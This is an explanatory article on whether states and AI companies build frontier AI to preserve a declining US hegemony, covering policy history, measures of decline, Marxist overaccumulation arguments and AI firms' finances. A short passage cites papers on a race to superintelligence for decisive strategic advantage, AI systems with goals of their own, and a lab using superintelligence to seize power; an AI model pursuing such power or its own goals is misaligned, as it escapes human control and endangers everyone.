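# AI, state control and declining powers: do states and companies build AI to hold on to their position?

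## What does it mean to say that AI is used to preserve a declining power?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, programming or recognising a face. Governments now count it as a source of national power, and the United States and China have both announced that they intend to lead the world in it. Some scholars, strategists and AI safety researchers (people who study how advanced AI could do great harm and how to prevent it) argue that a weakening power, usually the United States, is building advanced AI to keep its place, and that AI companies profit by bringing their most capable systems under the government's control. Some of them recommend this strategy, while others think it unjust, dangerous or bound to fail.

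A hegemon is a state strong enough to set the main rules of the international economy and security order, as the United States has done since the Second World War. The political economist Scott Timcke argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (2026) that a hegemon must both out-produce its rivals and organise the world economy around its own institutions, finance and standards. A country could therefore lead in AI without being a hegemon. A hegemon is in relative decline when it loses ground to other states, even if it is still growing in absolute terms. For example, an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year declines relative to one that grows by 5 per cent.

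Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are among the few companies that build them. One reason there are so few is the price of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run AI models. By Timcke's figures, OpenAI spent about $5 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and about $100 million training GPT-4 in 2023, and projections for later models range from $500 million to $1 billion.

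State control is a government's power to decide who may build, release, see or use an AI system, whether or not it owns the company. In late 2025 and early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which it could do without owning a share in it. According to *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, the designation was apparently meant to punish Anthropic and intimidate other firms.

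### From China's plan to America's, 2017 to 2025

- July 2017: China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a development plan for AI. China Justice Observer (2017) lists its three goals: to keep pace with the world's best by 2020, to achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and to lead the world by 2030.
- 2018: The US Department of Defense published a National Defense Strategy for an age of great-power competition. It grew out of an "offset strategy", a plan to keep a military edge over China and Russia through AI and other technology, as *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) recounts.
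- March 2021: The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, warned that American technological predominance was "under threat", a passage that *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes.
- 2022: Congress passed the CHIPS Act to subsidise chip-making at home. In October, under a separate rule, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.
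- October 2023: President Biden signed an executive order on the safe and secure development of AI.
- 2024: Biden raised tariffs on Chinese goods, semiconductors among them. Late in the year China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chip-makers need, one day after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. SETA's *America's AI dominance race*, a commentary from a Turkish research foundation, treats the two moves as a single escalation.
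- January 2025: President Trump revoked Biden's order and signed his own, with the aim of keeping American dominance in AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that, in Timcke's judgement, came near the frontier in spite of the chip restrictions.
- May 2025: Trump rescinded the AI Diffusion Framework, Biden's scheme for controlling AI exports.
- July 2025: Trump's officials published the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Its introduction begins with the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

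### Six claims

Nothing in that sequence settles whether the United States is declining, or whether anyone turned to AI for that reason. The account contains six separate claims:

1. A leading power is losing ground to other states.
2. Its government or its investors turn to AI for that reason.
3. AI companies gain by bringing their capabilities under state control.
4. The concentration of compute makes that control possible.
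5. Replacing workers with AI makes the strategy pay.
6. The strategy can work.

Writers often present these claims as steps in one story, and a reader persuaded of one may accept the rest without evidence. But each could be true even if the other five were false. Britain, for example, lost its leading position in the first half of the twentieth century, before AI existed. The claim about motive depends on what people believe, so it could be true of a government that spends heavily to stop a decline that is not happening. That mistake would be easy to make about the United States because, according to Phenomenal World (2026), the signs of its relative decline are also signs of its unparalleled strength. Joining a race also doesn't show that a country is falling behind. The White House compares the AI contest to the space race, which the United States won near the height of its power, and China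 set its goals for 2030 as a rising power.

A company can gain from the AI race without coming under anybody's control, so the claim about companies needs care. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) described the American plan as a green light for industry to move as fast as it liked in the name of global competition. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, praised the plan for removing roadblocks in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of tributes published by the administration. The collection is publicity, but it does show that some companies welcomed less interference. For the claim to be true, companies must gain from the control itself, for instance by giving the state a say over their models in return for contracts or protection from competitors that they could not get otherwise. That could also happen in a country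 whose position is secure, as it does with arms makers.

Compute can likewise give a government power over AI that it never exercises, whether the country is rising or declining. Compute may also be only part of what a government needs. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security* (2026) lists industrial coordination and adoption by institutions, alongside chips and data centres, among the things AI rivalry depends on.

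A private firm in any country can profit from replacing workers without any national strategy, and its owners can keep the gain. A state could also benefit from AI through better weapons or new medicines while everyone kept their jobs. The White House promised something close to this when it said that AI would improve workers' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". The claim that AI could preserve a declining power could be true even if no such power ever tried to use it that way. An attempt could also fail. Britain once tried to stop exports of its industrial technology, but, as Timcke notes, this did not prevent the United States from industrialising.

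The account is true only if all six claims are true, so the number of claims affects how much confidence it deserves. If, for illustration, each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. In practice, some of the claims probably support each other (officials who see a decline are more likely to look for a remedy), which would raise the figure. Even so, a strong case for one claim leaves most of the account unproved.

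### Intention, function and effect

A second difficulty is that the claim "AI is used to preserve American power" can be about intentions, functions or effects. Intentions are what officials, investors and executives are trying to achieve. The function of AI is the role it plays in an economy, planned or not, such as absorbing idle capital. Its effects are what it actually does to a country's wealth, security and standing.

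To establish an intention, one needs to know what people said, especially in private, and what they were willing to give up. There is some good evidence of this kind for the American government. Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States had to win the AI race "to remain the leading economic and military power". "Remain" matters because it implies keeping a position the country already holds. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios column about the Biden administration, whose officials talked in public about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs. The columnists recalled that in background conversations, senior officials always came back to China. Officials choose what to tell reporters even in background talks, so this is not direct evidence of their motives.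 But both administrations gave the same reason, though they agreed on little else.

Costly decisions would be better evidence than words. A government that forbids its own companies to make profitable sales to a rival, as Washington did with advanced chips in 2022, shows that it cares about the lead as well as the money. That doesn't show that it thinks the country is in decline, because a government at the peak of its power would also want to stay there. In one passage on the official page for the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration comes close to admitting decline. It says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid, and calls the trend troubling.

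The evidence is much thinner for investors. Most of them presumably want a return, and patriotic language may help them get it. New Left Review's *After AI* makes this point about the big technology companies, which can present victory over China as a matter of national survival whenever the promise of abundance stops persuading people. On that view the race narrative (the claim that one country must beat another to advanced AI) is a sales argument. The companies may also believe it, but their public statements could not show whether they do.

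Claims about function do not depend on anyone's motives. Timcke writes that AI investment "functions" as a response to crisis, in which owners of capital put money into AI because they cannot find enough profitable uses for it elsewhere. An investor could play a part in this without thinking about American power. But housing and government bonds also absorb a lot of money, so showing that AI does is not enough to support the claim. One would have to show that returns elsewhere had fallen before the boom, that capital moved into AI for lack of better options, and that ordinary expectations of profit do not explain the spending equally well. Timcke reports that private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese figure. That fits his explanation, but it also fits the explanation that investors expect AI to be enormously profitable. His own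 figures for Anthropic, whose annual revenue rose from about $5 billion in 2025 to $47 billion by mid-2026, favour the second explanation. He acknowledges that his evidence on the cost structure of AI is consistent with the Marxist hypothesis but does not prove it.

Effects are the hardest to establish, because one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without AI. They can also be the opposite of what was intended. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China is not obviously racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but may feel forced to if American talk of a race takes hold. A policy meant to protect the American lead would then have produced a stronger challenger. In the United States, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against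 regulating AI. The argument has this effect whether or not the politicians who use it believe it.

Timcke's article mixes claims about intention, function and effect. He calls AI development an "attempt" to establish a technological supremacy that might prolong American hegemony. This is a claim about intention, but he bases it mostly on an analysis of function. He also predicts an effect, that the attempt may fail and hasten the decline. All three claims may be right, but the investment figures support them to very different degrees.

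### Who uses the account

Strategists who favour American primacy, meaning a clear lead in power over every other state, give the most approving version of this account. American Global Strategies (2026), a consulting firm co-founded by Robert O'Brien, national security adviser in Trump's first term, warns that the American military lead is closing fast and that keeping an edge will depend heavily on AI. The historian Hal Brands, quoted in Alnajar's review of the 2026 book that Brands edited, writes that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board). These writers warn of decline and recommend AI as the response, but they do not accept the rest of the account. American Global Strategies expects AI to move workers on to more valuable tasks, and it wants light regulation and narrow export controls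 rather than tighter state control of the companies.

Some people who want the United States to stay strong question the pursuit of dominance in AI. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Bill Drexel (2026) calls breakaway dominance the default ambition of many American leaders but doubts that it is attainable, since Chinese laboratories trail by only months. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, makes a case for restraint instead of primacy.

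Critics of capitalism use much of the same story to condemn the strategy or predict its failure. They include Timcke, New Left Review and Goodell Ugalde, who interprets the AI boom, in a Queen's University report of March 2026, as a symptom of capital that can no longer find profitable outlets in ordinary production. Several draw on the historian Giovanni Arrighi, who held that leading powers turn to finance late in their reign. The critics are most confident about decline and least confident that AI will reverse it. An older version of the story put more weight on deliberate action. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, described AI development as the product of an alliance between corporate and military interests in a battle for hegemony.

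Researchers who fear concentrated power worry more about such efforts succeeding. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a national project that races to superintelligence to win a "decisive strategic advantage", a military lead large enough to effectively take over the world. The paper opposes the idea, partly because such systems would probably have goals of their own, but notes that some key decision-makers take it seriously. Researchers with this concern care about who would command the systems and whether anyone else could still refuse to comply, and little about whether the winning country had been declining.

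The sources disagree about where the threat lies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the objection that the race is mostly between American companies, and that many of the people who present it as a contest with China stand to gain from doing so. The CFR analysis also focuses on the companies, and warns that a laboratory with superintelligence could mount cyberattacks or build new weapons to seize power. It proposes a predictable balance between AI firms and the state, which would require giving the government more control over the companies in some respects and less freedom to punish them in others.

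## Is the United States a declining power?

Whether the United States fits the first of the six claims, that a leading power is losing ground to other states, depends on the measure. Between 1980 and 2026 the American share of world output fell by about a third on one standard measure and hardly changed on another. The answer also depends on the starting year, because the United States had a larger lead in 2001 than in 1980, and on the country used for comparison, because it has lost far more ground to China than to any other.

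### Output and manufacturing

Economists compare national economies by converting output into dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for price differences, so that a haircut counts the same in Shanghai as in Chicago even though it costs less in Shanghai. At market exchange rates, International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts compiled in Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* put American output for 2026 at $31.8 trillion, about 26 per cent of the world total of $123.6 trillion. At purchasing-power parity, the American share drops to about 14.5 per cent, because output in poorer countries counts for more and the world total rises to $219.2 trillion (IMF, 2025).

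Which economy is the largest also depends on the measure. The American economy is $11.2 trillion larger than China's at market exchange rates and $11.7 trillion smaller at purchasing power parity, according to the figures in StatisticsTimes' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026). Market rates are the better guide to what a country can buy abroad, such as oil or foreign companies, while parity is better for judging what a government can buy at home, such as soldiers' labour and roads.

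At purchasing power parity, the American share of world output has fallen fairly steadily from a little over a fifth in 1980. At market rates it has moved up and down with the dollar, from about a quarter in 1980 to about a third in the mid-1980s, when the dollar was very strong. Patel, Hansmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *American hegemony at a critical juncture, lessons from history's great powers*, put the market-rate share at around 40 per cent after the Second World War, 32 per cent in 2001 and 25 per cent in 2019. Measured this way, the share has clearly declined since 1945 or 2001, but not since 1980 or 2019.

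The decline is clearer in manufacturing. The United States' share of the world's manufacturing value added fell from about a quarter at the turn of the century to about a sixth in the early 2020s. China overtook the United States around 2010 and now has nearly 30 per cent. Patel and colleagues add that American factories lost about four million jobs over two decades. Some of the missing production is done for American companies such as Apple, which design goods at home and pay factories in Asia to make them. Those companies keep much of the profit, but in a long war the country would need factories at home.

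### Military spending, debt and the dollar

The United States still spends far more on its military than any other country. According to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, it spent $954 billion in 2025, a third of the world total and 2.8 times as much as China, down from 3.2 times in 2024. About half of that drop came from higher Chinese spending and the rest from lower American spending, mainly because the United States cut military aid to other countries, above all Ukraine. The aid cuts are weak evidence of a change in American forces, so the ten-year trend is a better guide. After inflation, American spending rose by 11 per cent between 2016 and 2025, while Chinese spending rose by 62 per cent.

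SIPRI converts budgets at market exchange rates, which understates what China gets for its money. If everything the Chinese military buys were as cheap as Chinese goods in general, its $336 billion would buy as much as about $710 billion does in the United States. That figure is probably too high, because China's price advantage is smaller for advanced weapons such as stealth bombers than for services such as haircuts, but the real gap between US and Chinese spending is still smaller than the gap at market exchange rates.

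Federal debt held by the public was about 25 per cent of GDP in 1980. *By the Numbers* (2026), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), puts it at 100.6 per cent in 2026, about twice the 50-year average. CBO expects it to pass the 1946 record of 106 per cent and reach 120 per cent in 2036. The 1946 record is a reason for caution about treating debt as a sign of decline, because the United States was then at the height of its power. But that debt came from a war that had just ended, whereas today's government is borrowing 5.8 per cent of GDP a year without a war on that scale.

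Writers on American decline most often quote the dollar's share of central banks' foreign currency reserves. It fell from 71.5 per cent in 2001 to 58.4 per cent in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *The International Role of the U.S. Dollar* (2023), and was 56.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). But 2001 was a high point. Richter's *Status of the US Dollar as Global Reserve Currency* traces a fall from 85.5 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1991, when inflation had shaken confidence in the dollar, and then a recovery. A weaker source, Wikipedia's *Reserve currencies*, gives 57.9 per cent for 1980, almost the same as today.

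Nor does a falling share mean that central banks are abandoning the dollar. IMF statisticians express all reserves in dollars, so when the dollar weakens, the euros in the total count for more. Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz (2025), in *Dollar’s Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter*, found that exchange rates explained nearly all of the apparent drop in the spring of 2025. The share can also fall when countries that hold few dollars build up their reserves. Goldberg and Hannaoui (2026), in *Drivers of Dollar Share in Foreign Exchange Reserves*, separated this effect from real changes of preference. Let w be a country's share of the world's reserves, s the share of its own reserves that it keeps in dollars, and S the dollar's share worldwide. Then, summing over countries,

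change in S = Σ (w at the end × change in s) + Σ ((s at the start − S at the start) × change in w).

The dollar's share of currency reserves can change because countries change their mix of currencies, or because some countries' reserves grow or shrink relative to others'. Between 2015 and 2020 the dollar's share fell by 6.8 percentage points. China, India and Russia moved away from the dollar, but across 69 countries the changes in mix roughly cancelled out. Much of the fall came from changes in the size of reserves, notably in Switzerland, which held relatively few dollars and was accumulating reserves quickly.

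That study ends before 2022, when Western sanctions froze much of Russia's reserves and gave other states a new reason to diversify. But Brad Setser and Alex Etra, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), report that the stock of dollar reserves has hardly changed in ten years, and that governments now hold more of their dollars through state banks and pension funds, whose holdings the reserve figures leave out. In a 2026 survey reported by EconoTimes, however, 74 per cent of central bankers expected the dollar's share to be lower in five years.

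### Why a leader might lose its lead

The political scientist Robert Gilpin gave the best-known general explanation of decline in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He argued that a state extends its control as long as it expects to gain more than it spends. Later gains cost more than early ones, so the state eventually stops expanding, but it must still pay for armies to protect what it has. Its allies contribute less than their share because they expect the leader to cover the difference. Rivals copy its technology without bearing the cost of inventing it, so staying ahead gets more expensive. At home, people get used to prosperity and consume more. Gilpin thought that in a mature dominant state, spending on protection and consumption grows at the expense of investment. Economic growth then slows, and the state can no longer afford its commitments. It must find new resources or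 give up some commitments, and in Gilpin's reading of history this imbalance usually ended in a great war.

The historian Paul Kennedy reached a similar conclusion in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which covers five centuries. He found that military power follows economic power with a lag, so a leading power has obligations it took on when it was relatively richer. He called the result "imperial overstretch" and thought the United States risked it, but he did not predict collapse. He estimated that a country with America's land, people and resources would naturally have perhaps 16 to 18 per cent of the world's wealth and power, and he attributed its 40 per cent in 1945 to unusual circumstances. On that view, much of the later decline was a return to normal. The American share of world output today is above Kennedy's range at market exchange rates and slightly below it at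 purchasing power parity.

Events since 1987 have only partly supported Kennedy's and Gilpin's arguments. The Soviet Union, which was more overstretched than the United States, collapsed within four years. Japan, which many Americans then expected to overtake them, stagnated. The costs of protection have not risen as a share of GDP either. Defence took about 6 per cent of GDP when Kennedy was writing, and in 2026 it takes 2.8 per cent, by CBO's figures, against a 50-year average of 4.1. Net interest on the debt has risen from an average of 2.1 per cent to 3.3. Together they take 6.1 per cent, close to the average of 6.2, but more of it now goes to creditors and less to the armed forces. Much of the debt came from tax cuts, pensions, health care and the response to two economic crises, which fits Gilpin's argument about consumption better than his argument about the cost of dominance. Gilpin's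 point about rivals copying the leader has held up best, since China grew rich largely by adopting technology that others had developed.

### Gross and net resources

The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *Unrivaled* (2018) that most of these comparisons use the wrong measures. GDP and military budgets are gross figures, which don't subtract what a country needs to feed its people, keep order and run inefficient industries. Only what is left over can serve as power abroad. He cites nineteenth-century China, which had a larger economy than Britain but lost the Opium Wars because most of China's output went to keeping a huge, poor population alive.

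Net resources are hard to count directly, so Beckley approximates them by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. He found that over the past two centuries this product predicted the winners of wars and disputes better than gross measures did. Based on IMF forecasts for 2026 and populations of about 345 million for the United States and 1.4 billion for China, the American figure is nearly ten times China's at market rates. At purchasing power parity it is a little over twice China's, even though the American economy is the smaller one by that measure.

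Beckley's measure supports his claim that the United States is still ahead, but it also shows a steep relative decline. In 1980 the Chinese economy was only about a tenth the size of the American one at purchasing power parity, and the American score was several hundred times China's. The measure's success in predicting wars does not show that it can predict who sets the rules of trade, where the total size of an economy may matter more. A country that sells most of its exports to China has reason to care about Chinese rules whether or not the average Chinese person is rich.

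### Forecasting from past empires

Patel and colleagues tried to put a date on American decline. They collected 29 empires that each controlled more than 1.2 million square miles, recorded when each began, peaked and ended, and fitted a cubic curve (one that can bend twice) to the territory it held over time. When they averaged the curves, the fall from the peak took 31 years for six empires of the industrial age, 66 years for the six largest empires, and 121 years for all 29.

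For the United States, the paper uses 1898, the year of the Spanish-American War, as the start and 2001 as the turning point, citing the attacks of 11 September, China's entry into the World Trade Organization and America's falling share of world output. Adding the three averages to 2001 gives 2032, 2067 and 2122. The abstract leaves out the last date and calls the first two "potential turning points", but in the paper itself they are end dates, when the American share of world output would return to its 1898 level.

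The result depends almost entirely on the choice of 2001 as the starting year. Patel and colleagues show the American share peaking at about 40 per cent after the Second World War. If one counts from 1950 instead, American primacy would have ended in 1981 by the industrial-age average, or in 2016 by the average for the largest empires. The method also uses only the declining half of each curve. Industrial-age empires took 174 years on average to reach their peak. Counting from 1898, that would put the American peak in 2072, so the same data could support a forecast that the United States is still rising.

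Six cases are too few for a stable average. Patel and colleagues report that ending the Spanish Empire in 1898 instead of about 1836, a disputed date, pushes both of the earlier dates back by almost ten years, because 62 extra years shared among six cases add about ten to the mean. The two groups of six contain only eight different empires between them, so their forecasts do not confirm each other. Every case in the sample has an end date, so the method could never have found a power that kept its position. The curves also describe land, whereas the forecast is about a share of GDP. Armies can take an empire's land in a few years, as the Allies took Japan's, but a rich economy rarely disappears that way.

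Patel and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including the use of land as a stand-in for power. They also searched histories of the fallen empires for recurring signs of decline, such as overextension and lost alliances. They found 13 and judged that all of them apply to the United States to some degree. The study did not compare these empires with powers that showed the same signs and recovered, so it cannot show how dangerous the signs are.

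### Is China declining too?

Beckley and Hal Brands argue in *Danger Zone* (2022) that China is a "peaking power". They say its boom relied on a young workforce, cheap resources and a world that welcomed its exports, and that these conditions are now disappearing. They expect slower growth and more hostile neighbours. They think the most dangerous state is one that has risen fast, sees its prospects worsening and decides to act before it is too late, and they cite Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 as examples.

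The demographic part of the thesis is well supported. China's working-age population peaked in the 2010s and its total population began to fall in 2022. The United Nations projects that China will have over a fifth fewer people of working age by 2050. China's share of world output at market exchange rates has fallen from about 18 per cent in 2021 to under 17 per cent, partly because of a weak currency and falling prices.

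Other evidence weighs against the view that China is declining. Its workforce has been shrinking for a decade, but its economy has still grown faster than America's because each worker produces more, and automation may make up for some of the future loss of workers. Forecasts in StatisticsTimes put growth in 2026 at 4.2 per cent for China and 2.1 per cent for the United States. China's military budget rose by 7.4 per cent in 2025, its largest increase in ten years, according to SIPRI. Long-range forecasts disagree widely. Among those that Patel and colleagues collected, one shows China's economy overtaking America's in the 2030s and falling behind again about 20 years later, another shows it moving narrowly ahead in the 2040s, and in others it is unlikely ever to overtake. China today is better described as slowing than declining. The prediction that peaking powers become aggressive also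 rests on only a handful of historical cases, as do the forecasts about the United States.

### Which kinds of decline are well supported

It is beyond reasonable doubt that the United States has declined relative to China since 1980, even on the measure that Beckley designed to correct the pessimists. The government's finances have just as clearly weakened, which limits what the country can do but does not change its rank. The case for decline relative to the whole world is weaker, because it depends on using purchasing power parity or on starting the count at a peak. The evidence for a flight from the dollar is poor. American officials therefore have reason to fear losing their lead over China, but nobody has a sound method for predicting when American primacy will end.

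## Why do some scholars read the AI boom as a symptom of decline?

Some Marxist scholars see the AI boom as a sign of a country's decline. They argue that investors pour money into AI because they cannot find enough profitable investments elsewhere, and that leading powers reach this point late in their period of dominance. Timcke published the fullest version of this argument in July 2026 in *tripleC*, a journal of critical communication studies. He accepts that AI is technically impressive but doubts that companies can earn enough from it to justify what they have spent.

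### Too much capital and too little profit

The owners of a profitable business usually invest part of their profits in more machines, shops or offices. After decades of this, they may have used up the best opportunities. Marxists speak of overaccumulation when owners hold more capital than they can invest at the usual rate of profit. Those owners can accept a lower return, leave money idle, send it abroad, or back something whose profits are too far off for anyone to check yet. Timcke thinks AI attracts so much money because its expected profits are that distant.

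He explains the shortage of good investments with a theory from the third volume of Marx's *Capital* (1894). Marx held that only human labour creates new value. A machine passes its own cost on to the goods it helps to make and adds nothing more. Workers create more value in a day than they receive in wages, and the difference, which Marx called surplus value, is the source of all profit. If c stands for spending on machinery and materials, v for wages and s for surplus value, then

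rate of profit = s / (c + v).

Suppose a firm spends 80 on machinery and 20 on wages, and its workers produce a surplus of 20. Its rate of profit is 20 / 100, or 20 per cent. If it spends 180 on machinery, with the same wages and surplus, the rate is 20 / 200, or 10 per cent. Total profit has not changed, but the owner has to invest twice as much capital to get it.

Marx argued that competition drives firms to invest in machinery. The first firm to buy a better machine can make its goods more cheaply than its rivals and still sell them at the old price, so it earns more. When the rivals buy the machine too, the price falls and the advantage disappears, but every firm still has to earn a return on the extra capital.

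Marx also listed forces that slow or reverse the fall in the rate of profit, such as longer hours, lower wages, cheaper machinery and foreign trade. Timcke finds several of them in AI. Researchers work very long hours, and workers in Kenya label training data for one or two dollars an hour. Computing also becomes more efficient, which should reduce the capital a company needs, but he argues that companies spend the savings on bigger models.

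When production yields too little profit, owners can instead buy claims on future profit, such as shares and bonds, which Marx called fictitious capital. Suppose a company sells shares for $100 million and builds a data centre with the money. If enthusiasm then triples the share price, investors hold shares worth $300 million, but the economy still has one $100 million data centre. The other $200 million reflects profits that investors expect. Those profits may arrive, but Timcke expects a financial crisis if they do not.

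### Arrighi's cycles

Marx's theory applies to capitalism in general, so it cannot show that a particular country is declining. Timcke therefore turns to Giovanni Arrighi's *The Long Twentieth Century* (1994), which divides the history of capitalism into long cycles, each under a leading power. Early in a cycle, capital goes into trade and production. Later, competitors catch up, returns in the leader's main industries fall, and capital moves into lending and speculation. Arrighi called this late phase financial expansion and, following the historian Fernand Braudel, saw it as a "sign of autumn".

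- **Dutch:** In the seventeenth century Dutch merchants dominated European shipping and much of the trade with Asia. In the eighteenth they moved out of trade and into lending, and the British government became one of their main borrowers.
- **British:** In the mid-nineteenth century Britain led the world in textiles, iron and machinery. As Germany and the United States caught up, British capital went into the City of London and into loans abroad, some of which paid for American railways. London remained the world's financial centre after British industry had lost its lead.
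- **American:** After 1945 the United States led in manufacturing, aircraft, electronics and chemicals. Manufacturing became less profitable from the 1970s, and capital moved into finance, property and services. Timcke cites an estimate that finance's share of American corporate profits rose from 10 per cent in 1980 to 40 per cent in 2006.

Arrighi also described an earlier cycle centred on Genoa. He thought that financial expansion enriches the leading power for a while because other countries' money passes through its markets, as he saw in Britain before the First World War. A country in decline can therefore look stronger than it has for decades.

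Timcke places the AI boom in the American autumn, though he counts data centres, chips and research as real productive investment, of the kind that belongs to the early part of a cycle. He gives more weight to high valuations and a willingness to put up with losses, which look to him like financial expansion. He calls it "structurally improbable in the medium term" that China will take over from the United States as the United States took over from Britain. In his view, China holds down wages and so cannot buy enough of the world's goods to organise the world economy as the United States did. It also depends on foreign chip-makers and holds much of its reserves in dollars. He expects a long, unstable period with no clear leader.

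Other Marxists reach a similar conclusion through different arguments. An article on Sidecar, New Left Review's blog, focuses on how companies pay for the boom. Technology companies used to fund data centres mostly from their own cash flow and money from shareholders, but now they increasingly borrow. Some also finance their own customers. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys its chips. Meta arranged for a joint venture to own a $30 billion data centre in Louisiana, so that bondholders would carry much of the risk if AI disappointed.

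Another version, written for Canadian policymakers, draws on Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy's *Monopoly Capital* (1966), which argued that large firms facing little competition make more profit than they can usefully reinvest. On this view, AI soaks up the excess, partly because organisations buy it to look modern and partly because investment in one narrow sector attracts more investment. Tariffs and export controls add to the surplus by closing off some of the foreign markets that once absorbed it.

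### Timcke's figures and the accounts of late 2026

Timcke's evidence about AI companies comes from their spending, losses and valuations. The cost of training a leading model, excluding data centres, staff and answering users' requests, rose about twentyfold between 2020 and 2023. Microsoft, Google and Meta each committed between $60 billion and $100 billion to AI infrastructure for 2024 to 2027. Elon Musk's company xAI was reportedly losing $1 billion a month. OpenAI had signed a $300 billion computing deal with Oracle, equal to its valuation at the time. Timcke warns that the leading companies had published no audited accounts, so he had to infer the growing weight of capital from estimates.

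Several of his figures date from 2025, and the companies' finances have changed a great deal since then. The table compares his numbers with those for late 2026. It estimates Anthropic's recent revenue by multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four.

| | Timcke's 2025 figures | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, annualised revenue | $12 billion | about $50 billion |
| OpenAI, valuation | $300 billion | $1.25 trillion |
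| OpenAI, valuation divided by revenue | 25 | 25 |
| Anthropic, annualised revenue | $5 billion | about $68 billion |
| Anthropic, valuation | $61 billion | $1.75 trillion |
| Anthropic, valuation divided by revenue | 12 | 26 |

The growth in revenue is the strongest evidence against the crisis account. Timcke wrote that AI companies might face permanent barriers to profitability, yet Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. It then lost $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because it had bought expensive computing on short-term contracts, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without share-based pay and charitable charges, its operating profit would have been 15 per cent of revenue, down from 19 per cent.

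The cause of that loss also weakens Timcke's argument. He expects overproduction in AI to take the form of computing capacity that nobody can use at a profit, but Anthropic paid far more for computing at short notice than under its long-term contracts, which suggests that capacity was scarce. He also contradicts himself about the cost of serving users. He describes a trained model as a machine that serves extra users at almost no cost, but he also says that OpenAI's prices do not cover what its users cost. If serving users were almost free, Anthropic would not have needed so much extra computing as its sales grew.

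OpenAI fits his account better. It had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the previous quarter, but its total loss grew. The adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing, and at the end of November it was about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

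Timcke acknowledged that advertising might improve the companies' prospects. OpenAI began showing advertisements in February 2026 and by August expected them to bring in $1 billion a year, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). That is about 2 per cent of its revenue. Timcke's prediction that competition would squeeze prices has held up better. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in 2026, and price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second quarter and the third.

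The companies' spending commitments are still very large relative to their income. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing, and that total equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. It excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that the company needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

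Investors are betting on that kind of growth. A company that keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit and sells for 25 times its revenue costs 100 times its annual profit, so a buyer needs revenue to grow several times over. OpenAI's ratio of valuation to revenue has not changed since Timcke wrote, because both roughly quadrupled. Anthropic's ratio appears to have doubled, but that comparison is less reliable. Timcke divided a March 2025 valuation by revenue the company reached only that summer, so the ratio in March was higher than 12.

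New Left Review quotes an estimate by the bank JP Morgan that AI providers would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn a 10 per cent return on their expected investment. On Timcke's 2025 figures, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was under 3 per cent of that. By late 2026 it was about 18 per cent, not counting AI sales by Google, Microsoft and others. The industry is still far short of the target, which rises with every new data centre, but has come much closer in little more than a year.

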